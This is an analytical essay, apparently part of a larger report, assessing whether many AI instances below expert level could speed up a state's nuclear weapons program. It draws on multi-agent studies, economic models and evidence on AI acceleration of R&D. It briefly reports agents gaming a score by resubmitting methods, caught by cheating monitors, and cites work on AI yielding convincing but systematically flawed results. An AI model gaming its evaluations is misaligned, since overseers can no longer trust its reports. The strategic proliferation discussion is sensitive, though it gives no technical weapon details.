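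### Mathematical proofs and research proposals

Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to verify, because mathematicians can write them in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but nobody has to follow the whole argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude produced with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, originally ran to 17.4 million lines. That was too long for a human referee to read line by line, though Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

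In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Few employers would pay a human mathematician to fail that often, but a model can fail on thousands of problems at little expense if a computer can discard the bad proofs.

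Checking was not always that easy. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes formal proof in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. And a model that solves open problems is hardly below expert level in mathematics. The run is good evidence that a low success rate can still be productive, but it doesn't show that weak instances would have found the same proofs.

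Research proposals have no automatic checker like Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

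Under the jury theorem, a majority vote of 101 independent judges with Fable 5's 60% accuracy would be right 98% of the time. But Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although their instructions warned them not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. If a hundred copies shared this bias, their majority vote on such pairs would usually be wrong.

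A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting, but Baig and colleagues found no consistent gain for the other four models they tested at different effort settings.

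Newer models have not closed the gap. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found two newer models near chance and one below it. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz writes that scores decline over time once a shortcut in the test is removed, and suggests that the models may just have a different research philosophy from the people who supplied the answers. That is possible, since the researchers' own preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time before the discussions. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals were better, so a low score could mean that a model's judgement is poor or only that it is unusual.

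Generating more proposals doesn't get around the difficulty. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models and compared them with papers that researchers published later. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. A weapons program that ranked such proposals by how well they read would therefore learn little about which would work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes judging a method before spending time and computing power on it as a fundamental bottleneck for AI research agents.

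Models do better when they can see the results of their experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on tasks where experiments return results, and the best model outperformed the experts. Models also seem to be better at planning a study than at deciding what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. That finding may not carry over from political science to weapons research. A weapons program could let its instances learn from experimental results only if it had working laboratories.

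### Which weapons work is cheap to check

Coding has the most convenient verifiers of the four kinds of work in the argument. A computer can quickly run a test suite on hundreds of attempted repairs, and it doesn't matter if nearly all of them fail. Moving old software to new machines suits this approach especially well, because staff can compare the new version's output with the old one's. But a test suite for a simulation can't replace the physical test results that a new weapons program lacks.

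Calculation is similar. A program can check a proposed solution to a well-posed problem by putting it back into the equations, solving the problem by a different method, or sometimes using a proof checker. Many attempts can then replace a better mathematician, but not the designer who chooses the approximations. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a related distinction for AI safety work. AI is suited to tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify, but people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

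Some parts of a literature review are easy to check. A simple search can confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the figure attributed to it. Repetition also helps find papers, because a program can merge the lists from fifty searches and quickly discard the irrelevant ones. It's much harder to notice a paper that every instance missed, or to decide which of two conflicting measurements to trust. Resolving the conflict takes a specialist in the subject or someone who can repeat the measurement.

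Troubleshooting physical equipment relies most heavily on slow tests. Suppose each suggested fix takes a day to try. If one suggestion in twenty works, staff who try them one at a time need twenty days on average. With an expert whose suggestions work half the time, they need two. Adding a thousand AI instances would produce more suggestions but wouldn't speed up the tests. A program with several identical test rigs could try fixes in parallel. An experienced engineer could also rule out bad suggestions beforehand, but then the program would still need a specialist.

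## Dividing a project among many instances

A program can divide one project among many instances instead of giving them all the same problem. A lead splits the project into jobs, workers do them, reviewers check the results, and someone merges the results into one product. People or AI instances can fill any of these roles.

### From the split to the merge

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system that divides a web search among several instances. A lead instance plans the search and writes instructions for several workers, which search at the same time and report back. The lead decides whether it needs another round and then writes the answer. A separate instance finds the sources that support each claim.

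Dividing a project vaguely wastes work. When the lead wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker researched the 2021 shortage in the car industry while two others duplicated each other's searches on supply chains in 2025. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Whoever writes these instructions has to know roughly what the project's parts are.

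Workers can also lose track of the project as a whole. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in early 2026. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. No instance led the others. Each picked an obvious next job and left a file to show it had taken it. An instance began every session with no memory of the project, so it first had to read notes from earlier sessions. Instances often wrote code that duplicated existing functions, so Carlini assigned one to remove the duplicates.

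Automated tests were the main check on the instances' work in this project. Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests and the rest of the instances' working environment, because a faulty test would lead the instances to solve the wrong problem. A weapons program could have another instance review the work, though that instance would tend to miss mistakes it would make itself.

Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when merged. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Each instance had worked on a different fault until they got stuck compiling the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The kernel was "one giant task", so they all hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files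 and the new compiler handle a random selection. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, so each instance could look for a different fault. The idea came from a person, and it depended on having a finished product to compare with, which a country building its first weapon lacks.

The instances produced a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, with some help from GCC on one of them. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and Carlini judged its code far below an expert's. This is close to what the weapons argument describes, because workers below expert level made something large that mostly worked. But compilers are a favourable case, because programmers had already written large collections of tests for them.

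### Why more workers may not replace better ones

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because one of its thousands of components, a type of seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. Leaving out capital such as machinery, expected output is

$$Y = nB\,q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n.$$

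Here $n$ is the number of tasks, each done by one worker, and $B$ is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. A worker's quality $q$ is the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. A quality of 0.95 could mean that the worker has a 5% chance of ruining the product or always lowers its value by 5%.

Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, the whole project succeeds about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds about 82% of the time. An instance only slightly less reliable than an expert at each step can therefore be much less reliable over the whole project.

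Kremer assumes that extra workers can't make up for poor ones within a chain of tasks, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. A program with many instances could still repeat the whole chain. Three independent runs, each with a 95% chance of success at each step, would have a 74% chance of at least one success, but the program would have to identify which runs succeeded.

Much of the work in a weapons program tolerates errors better than this model assumes. A literature survey that misses one paper is still useful, and a mistake in one maintenance job needn't affect the others. The model fits better where each result feeds into the next, as when engineers choose dimensions based on a simulation that used a wrong material property.

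Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers have limited time, so when machines take over some tasks, people can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose that AI instances take over ten of the 20 steps at the same 95% reliability as the staff, who use the time saved to raise their own ten steps to 99%. The project then succeeds 54% of the time instead of 36%, even though the AI is no more reliable than the staff were on the steps it took over.

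How much time the staff save also depends on the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) presents a model in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row, and the gain depends on how closely the steps that suit AI cluster together. The staff can hand over ten such steps all at once if they are next to each other, but have to hand the work over ten times if those steps alternate with ones that only people can do. It can even be worthwhile to give the AI a step that people do better, if that step lies in the middle of a chain.

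### Communication costs

Workers whose jobs depend on each other also have to communicate. Frederick Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take time to learn the project, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the staff. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 8 people form 28 pairs, 32 form 496, and 1,000 form 499,500.

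In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for a similar effect among AI agents by giving eight web-application projects to groups of 1 to 32 agents. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose, while the total kept rising. The experiment suggests that larger groups spent a growing share of their effort on coordination. It doesn't establish eight as the best group size, because a low figure per agent may only mean that each agent did less.

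Brooks's remedy was to organise programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one person in charge. Wu and colleagues built an AI version in which a coordinator assigns jobs and most messages go through it. The system's work was about as good as that of other multi-agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer. With this design, a thousand workers need only a thousand links to the coordinator, but one coordinator would struggle to read everything they sent. If each lead could handle ten others, the program would need 111 leads on three levels. Each level would have to summarise its results for the one above, and could leave out important facts.

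This overhead applies only to work that needs coordination, so Brooks's rule is a weak objection to using AI for many unrelated jobs.

### Checking and redoing single steps

The O-ring calculation assumes that nobody corrects a mistake before the next step. Suppose instead that a reviewer catches every mistake and a worker then redoes the step once. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so all 20 steps succeed 95% of the time instead of 36%. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, all 20 steps succeed 59% of the time.

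Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item before spending more work on it. The best workers should then do the last stages, because a mistake at the end wastes all the earlier work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. A weapons program could divide its work the same way, with AI instances doing the early drafts and calculations and experienced staff doing the final stages.

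*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting errors at each step can let language models complete a very long task. The researchers used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading language models had been failing with more than about six disks (63 moves). The researchers used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They treated each move as a separate job, had several instances vote on it, and accepted the first answer to get $k$ votes ahead of every other. They also discarded badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

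If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 6,860 steps. All 20 steps of the earlier project would then succeed 99.7% of the time, using about 67 votes in total. With a required lead of six votes, a million steps would all succeed 98% of the time.

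This works only if someone can divide the project into small steps beforehand and the right answer at each step is more likely than any particular wrong one. The puzzle is already divided into moves, but in a research project, finding the steps is often a large part of the work. If the instances tend to make the same errors, a wrong answer can be the most likely one. Redoing a step is impractical if each attempt uses up scarce material, and checking it does little good if the fault appears only after the results are merged.

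### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The four kinds of team ranged from workers that never communicated to workers that had a lead and could also talk to each other. The study tested 260 combinations of task set, agent setup and model, using nine models from three companies. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less. The table gives the results for five of the six sets.

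| Work | Change in success rate compared with a single agent, from worst to best team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, averaged over all six sets. They did best in financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, and a lead could combine what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three moves. A team split the task into looking up the recipe, checking the materials and making the object, although only the last step needed its own agent.

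Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This partly supports the argument that many instances could speed up a weapons program, because it suggests that teams help most where one instance usually fails. But the work also has to be divisible, and the Minecraft results show how much worse a team can do when each step depends on the one before.

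Anthropic reported a larger gain for web research. On the company's own test, a team of workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, led by Claude Opus 4, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. On another web-search test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work in total.

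A state that can afford more computing may care less about the best use of a fixed budget than about what a bigger one could buy, which is closer to what Anthropic compared. Neither source provides much evidence about thousands of instances, since the largest team that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested had nine agents.

### Two larger research projects

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, comes closer to the research support that a weapons program might want. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it takes a question and a dataset from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten jobs, with some instances searching the literature and others analysing the data. It adds summaries of their findings to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next jobs. In an average run, it completes about 200 jobs, reads about 1,500 papers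 and runs about 42,000 lines of code.

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a run does about four months of expert work, assuming an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis. Academic groups working with the company estimated six months on average. These figures probably overstate the time saved, because few experts would read 1,500 papers to answer one question. By the groups' estimates, twenty cycles also produced only about twice as much useful work as five.

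Scientists checked 102 statements from three of the reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for data analysis and 82.1% for literature review, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together. In one run, Kosmos ruled out an explanation for chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice, although it had only chemical levels from a single point in time and would have needed measurements over time.

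If a fifth of the statements in a report are wrong, a specialist who can recognise the errors could still save a lot of time by using it. But a conclusion that depended on ten of the statements would have all ten right only about 10% of the time, if the errors were independent.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a task with a clearer measure of success, which was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and posted the result for the others to read. Another instance checked the code for cheating, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model.

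Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the AI because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the best of about 150 scores is partly luck. Even so, the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

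Communication seems to have helped the agents. In a test on flattery, they achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Without the literature survey, the figure fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, so these differences may be due to chance. The agents also explored less widely than their number might suggest, as 98% of the proposals for flattery used the same basic method. The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

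### What the human staff must supply

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed human direction. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. But people had already decided which behaviours to reduce, how to measure them and what counted as cheating. When the agents worked toward only one test of a behaviour, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Choosing a good set of measures was therefore an important human contribution, as it was in Carlini's compiler project.

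The staff of a weapons program would have to split the project, set its priorities and integrate the results. Competent scientists and engineers who don't lead their field could probably do much of the splitting. Engineers routinely divide software into modules, and published histories of earlier programs describe the main parts of the work. The lead may not need to be the most capable member of the team. In web-research tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, strong workers under a weak lead did better than weak workers under a strong lead, whichever company's models they used. That result concerns AI leads, but it suggests that a merely competent lead can get good work out of capable workers. Splitting the project is harder when its parts interact in ways that only an experienced designer would expect.

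Cheap AI labour makes it less important to set priorities well. A manager who can't tell which of five approaches is best could have instances study all five on paper, whereas a program with few specialists might have to choose one at the start. The manager must still eventually choose which approach to pursue in the laboratory, and *TASTE* gives little reason to trust current models with that choice.

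Leading experts would be hardest to replace when the instances' work has to be integrated. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that when research is hard to supervise, AI can produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Their paper is about AI safety, but a physicist who has never worked on a weapon would have the same trouble noticing errors in a merged design study. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed Livermore's experts to tell them that their design would have worked.

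## From labour saved to time saved

Even if AI instances do a lot of useful work for a weapons program, the weapon is finished sooner only if that work was holding the program up. The time saved depends on how much of the program's time AI can affect and on what the staff would otherwise be waiting for.

### The limit on speeding up part of a program

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any job with one part that someone can speed up and another that nobody can. If AI can speed up a fraction $f$ of a program's time, and makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

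$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

The denominator is the program's new length as a share of its old one. The part AI can't affect still takes $1-f$, and the other part shrinks from $f$ to $f/s$.

Suppose a program would take ten years without AI. If AI makes the work that fills 40% of that time ten times faster, $S$ is $1/(0.6+0.04)$, or 1.56, and the program takes 6.4 years. The other work still takes six years however fast the AI is, so $S$ can't exceed 1.67. If the work that AI speeds up by the same factor fills 70% of the time instead, $S$ is 2.7 and the program takes 3.7 years.

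Small speed-ups achieve much of the possible saving. In the first case, the program can save at most four years. Doubling the speed of the work that AI can affect saves two years, and a tenfold speed-up saves 3.6. Going from ten times to a hundred times faster saves only about four more months. This partly supports the weapons argument, because instances well below expert level might still double the speed of some work. But a program that already has enough instances gains little from adding thousands more.

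Amdahl's law assumes that the two parts of the job happen one after the other. Many tasks in a real program overlap, so $f$ can differ greatly from the share of working hours that AI could take over.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is illustrative. Its numbers are fictional and don't describe any real program.

| Task | Can start after | Months | Staff | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
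| Build the production plant | (at once) | 36 | 200 | 7,200 |
| Produce the material | Plant is finished | 18 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Design and software | (at once) | 24 | 400 | 9,600 |
| Test components | Design is finished | 12 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Assembly and final test | Material and component tests are finished | 6 | 50 | 300 |

The plant, the material and the final assembly take 60 months in sequence. The design, the component tests and the final assembly take 42 months. The first sequence is the critical path, so the designers could finish 18 months late without delaying the program.

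Suppose AI makes design and software ten times faster, so that the same staff finish in 2.4 months instead of 24. The program saves 8,640 person-months, or 43% of all its labour, but still finishes in month 60. Using design's 48% share of the labour as $f$ in Amdahl's law would give a predicted speed-up of 1.75 and a finish in month 34.

Suppose instead that AI only helps the plant's engineers find faults, and the plant opens three months early. This saves 600 person-months, about 3% of the labour, but the program finishes in month 57.

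The critical path also depends on what the program already has. A state with a stock of the material could skip the first two tasks and would need 42 months without AI. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the program would take 20.4 months, less than half as long. The same speedup would save no time for a state without the stock.

In a real schedule, savings off the critical path can have some effect on the finishing date. An early design might show that the plant needs to be a different size, which would save time if the builders found out soon enough. Managers could also move designers to the plant once AI had taken over their work, though many would be of little use there. But the number of person-months saved is a poor guide to how much the finishing date would change.

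### Replacing plant and materials with labour

A program short of equipment might be able to make up for it with more labour. Economists describe how easily producers can do this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A high elasticity means that one input readily replaces the other. A common formula for output $Y$ is

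$$Y = \left(aL^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Here $L$ is labour, including the work of AI instances, and $K$ is all physical inputs, such as materials, plant and test equipment. The weight on labour, $a$, is between 0 and 1. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and AI then increases labour while the physical inputs stay the same.

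| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

For elasticities of 0 and 1, the table uses the formula's limits. At 0, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry, so extra drivers achieve nothing. At 0.5, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with $a$ in place of $f$ and $L$ in place of $s$. People who disagree over whether cheap AI labour could greatly speed up a weapons program are partly disagreeing over which row of this table is closest to reality.

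The elasticity is likely to be near zero in the short run and higher in the long run. No amount of thinking will replace a plant's missing machine this month, but over several years engineers can redesign the process, find a different supplier or work out how to waste less material. The elasticity also varies by task. A software team can often write more efficient code instead of buying a faster computer, but a team waiting for a test range can't do much at a desk to shorten the wait.

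Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineer, expects physical resources such as laboratories, production lines and test ranges to become the main constraint on weapons development if AI makes intelligence abundant. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lavelle argues that skilled human intelligence is currently the scarcest input at every step, from the first idea to mass production. Even with abundant intelligence, a new material would still need a laboratory, and a prototype would still need testing. Lavelle was writing about AI at least as capable as people at any job done on a computer, so the point applies with more force to sub-expert instances. Lavelle reasons from how weapons development works and doesn't measure how long the physical steps take.

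The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to the official history, Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962). About 63% of this went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the main uranium plants were, and about 21% went to the plutonium site at Hanford. Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs, accounted for only about 4%, so the project would have cost almost as much even if AI had done all of Los Alamos's work for free.

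Dates are more useful than spending here, though, because a low-cost task can still delay an expensive project. Los Alamos had the Hiroshima bomb ready by early May 1945 except for its uranium parts, and finished the last of those in late July. Producing the uranium was on the critical path, so a faster design team would not have had that bomb ready any sooner.

The plutonium bomb is a better case for the weapons argument. In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos discovered that its preferred design would not work with the plutonium Hanford would produce. It reorganised around an alternative, and staff were still solving problems with it in the months before the first test in July 1945. Hanford was delivering plutonium by then, so design and production were both close to the critical path. Faster calculation and troubleshooting might have saved some time, but probably not much before the plutonium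 supply became the limit.

### How desk work could shorten physical work

People who expect large savings can reasonably argue that desk work done by AI could save time on the physical part of the program. Better calculation could reduce the number of physical trials, faster diagnosis could shorten the time between them, and working on several designs at once could lower the risk of a dead end.

Civilian engineering provides good evidence for the first reply. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 airliner around 1980, but only 11 for the 787 a quarter of a century later. Computer simulation accounts for much of the difference. But Boeing still delivered the first 787 more than three years late, mainly because of problems with suppliers and assembly, so physical work other than wind-tunnel testing set the delivery date.

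The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992. Its nuclear laboratories have instead used simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether existing weapons still work, which they could do because they had data from more than a thousand earlier tests. A new program lacks such data, but its staff could still use calculation to avoid trials that were certain to fail, or to learn more from each trial they ran.

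Suppose a part needs 20 rounds of work, each with 15 days to make it, 5 to test it and 10 to diagnose what went wrong, for a total of 600 days. If AI cuts diagnosis to one day per round, the total falls to 420 days. If better diagnosis also cuts the number of rounds to 15, the total falls to 315. Faster diagnosis helps a program most when diagnosis takes up a large part of each round, and helps little when the workshop has a long queue.

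Some recent evidence shows that AI is getting better at diagnosis. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the risk report that the company published in August 2026, gives scores of 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model known as Model 2. These were the harder problems, because Anthropic had left out those that an earlier model could reliably solve. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

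Those problems arose at a software company, where records of what happened are usually plentiful. A faulty machine may leave few records, and someone may have to take it apart to learn more. The troubleshooting tests in virology are closer to physical work, but they measure whether an answer is right, not how many days it saves.

Lavelle illustrates the value of feedback with an example from the Second World War. Pilots reported that the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter, had poor range and performed badly at altitude, and engineers responded by fitting the Merlin engine, which greatly improved the aircraft. The example supports the second reply, because the engineers needed to know what was wrong before they could fix it. It also shows how much a quick fix can depend on existing hardware, since the Merlin was already in production for other aircraft.

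The Manhattan Project supports the third reply. Its leaders paid for several ways of producing nuclear material at once because they didn't know which would work. Los Alamos had also begun studying an alternative plutonium design before the preferred one failed. If it had studied only the preferred design, it would have had to start again in 1944.

If each design takes two years to try and has an independent 50% chance of working, a program that tries one at a time needs four years on average. A program that tries three at once has an 87.5% chance of success after two years, but it needs three sets of equipment. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on this kind of duplication. AI makes it cheap to study ten designs on paper, but the program would still have to pay for the equipment to build them.

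The evidence is therefore strongest for better calculation, at least where good test data exist. There is evidence that AI can diagnose problems, but little evidence that this shortens physical projects. Parallel designs have a good historical precedent, but it relied on an enormous budget.

### What trials of programmers have found

Measurements of how much AI speeds up real work come mostly from software. The best-known is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

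The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The programmers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR then ran a larger experiment with newer tools, and the results, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. But they probably understate the speed-up, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. METR therefore decided to change the experiment's design.

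In a survey about work in early 2026, METR asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answers were about 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt self-reports like these, but the difference between the two answers is still informative. One likely reason for it is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A programmer who makes ten charts in the time it used to take to make one is working ten times faster, but perhaps only the first chart mattered. A weapons program could similarly produce many more reports and simulations without getting much closer to a weapon.

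Some work that appears finished also needs more labour. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, examined AI agents' software repairs that had passed automated tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Counting every repair that passes its tests as labour saved would therefore overstate the saving, since someone has to improve or replace the rejected ones.

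None of these studies measured how much sooner a whole project finished. Most involved people working on separate tasks, and programmers can work faster without the project finishing sooner. For the software part of a weapons program, the studies are reasonable, if dated, evidence about $s$ in Amdahl's law, but they provide no evidence about $f$.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

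AI companies are the best place to look for evidence of AI speeding up a whole research organisation, because they use AI more heavily than almost anyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or worked closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but didn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

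This is roughly the arrangement in the weapons argument, with thousands of instances working for a skilled staff, although many of Anthropic's instances are probably at expert level or above in their tasks. Research has sped up much less than these numbers might suggest.

The most dramatic figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before the company had AI coding tools. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

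Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what the figure implies for research. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution again, this time between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as much research. That would need only twice as much code. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that an eightfold increase in code is impossible under those assumptions. Either some of the new code replaces other work, for example by letting researchers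 test many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, or much of it has little value.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speed-up of labour more carefully. AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have all its technical staff do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. The post says it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level. Even if it had, research would not have become four times faster, because researchers would still have had to wait for experiments to run.

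Anthropic's own estimate for its AI research as a whole was lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress is one of the company's thresholds, and Anthropic treats a doubling caused by automated research as an early warning of much faster change.

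METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

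METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also thought Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

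Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported a much larger speedup, saying they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the informal polls behind this figure very weak evidence, partly because speeding up each person doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

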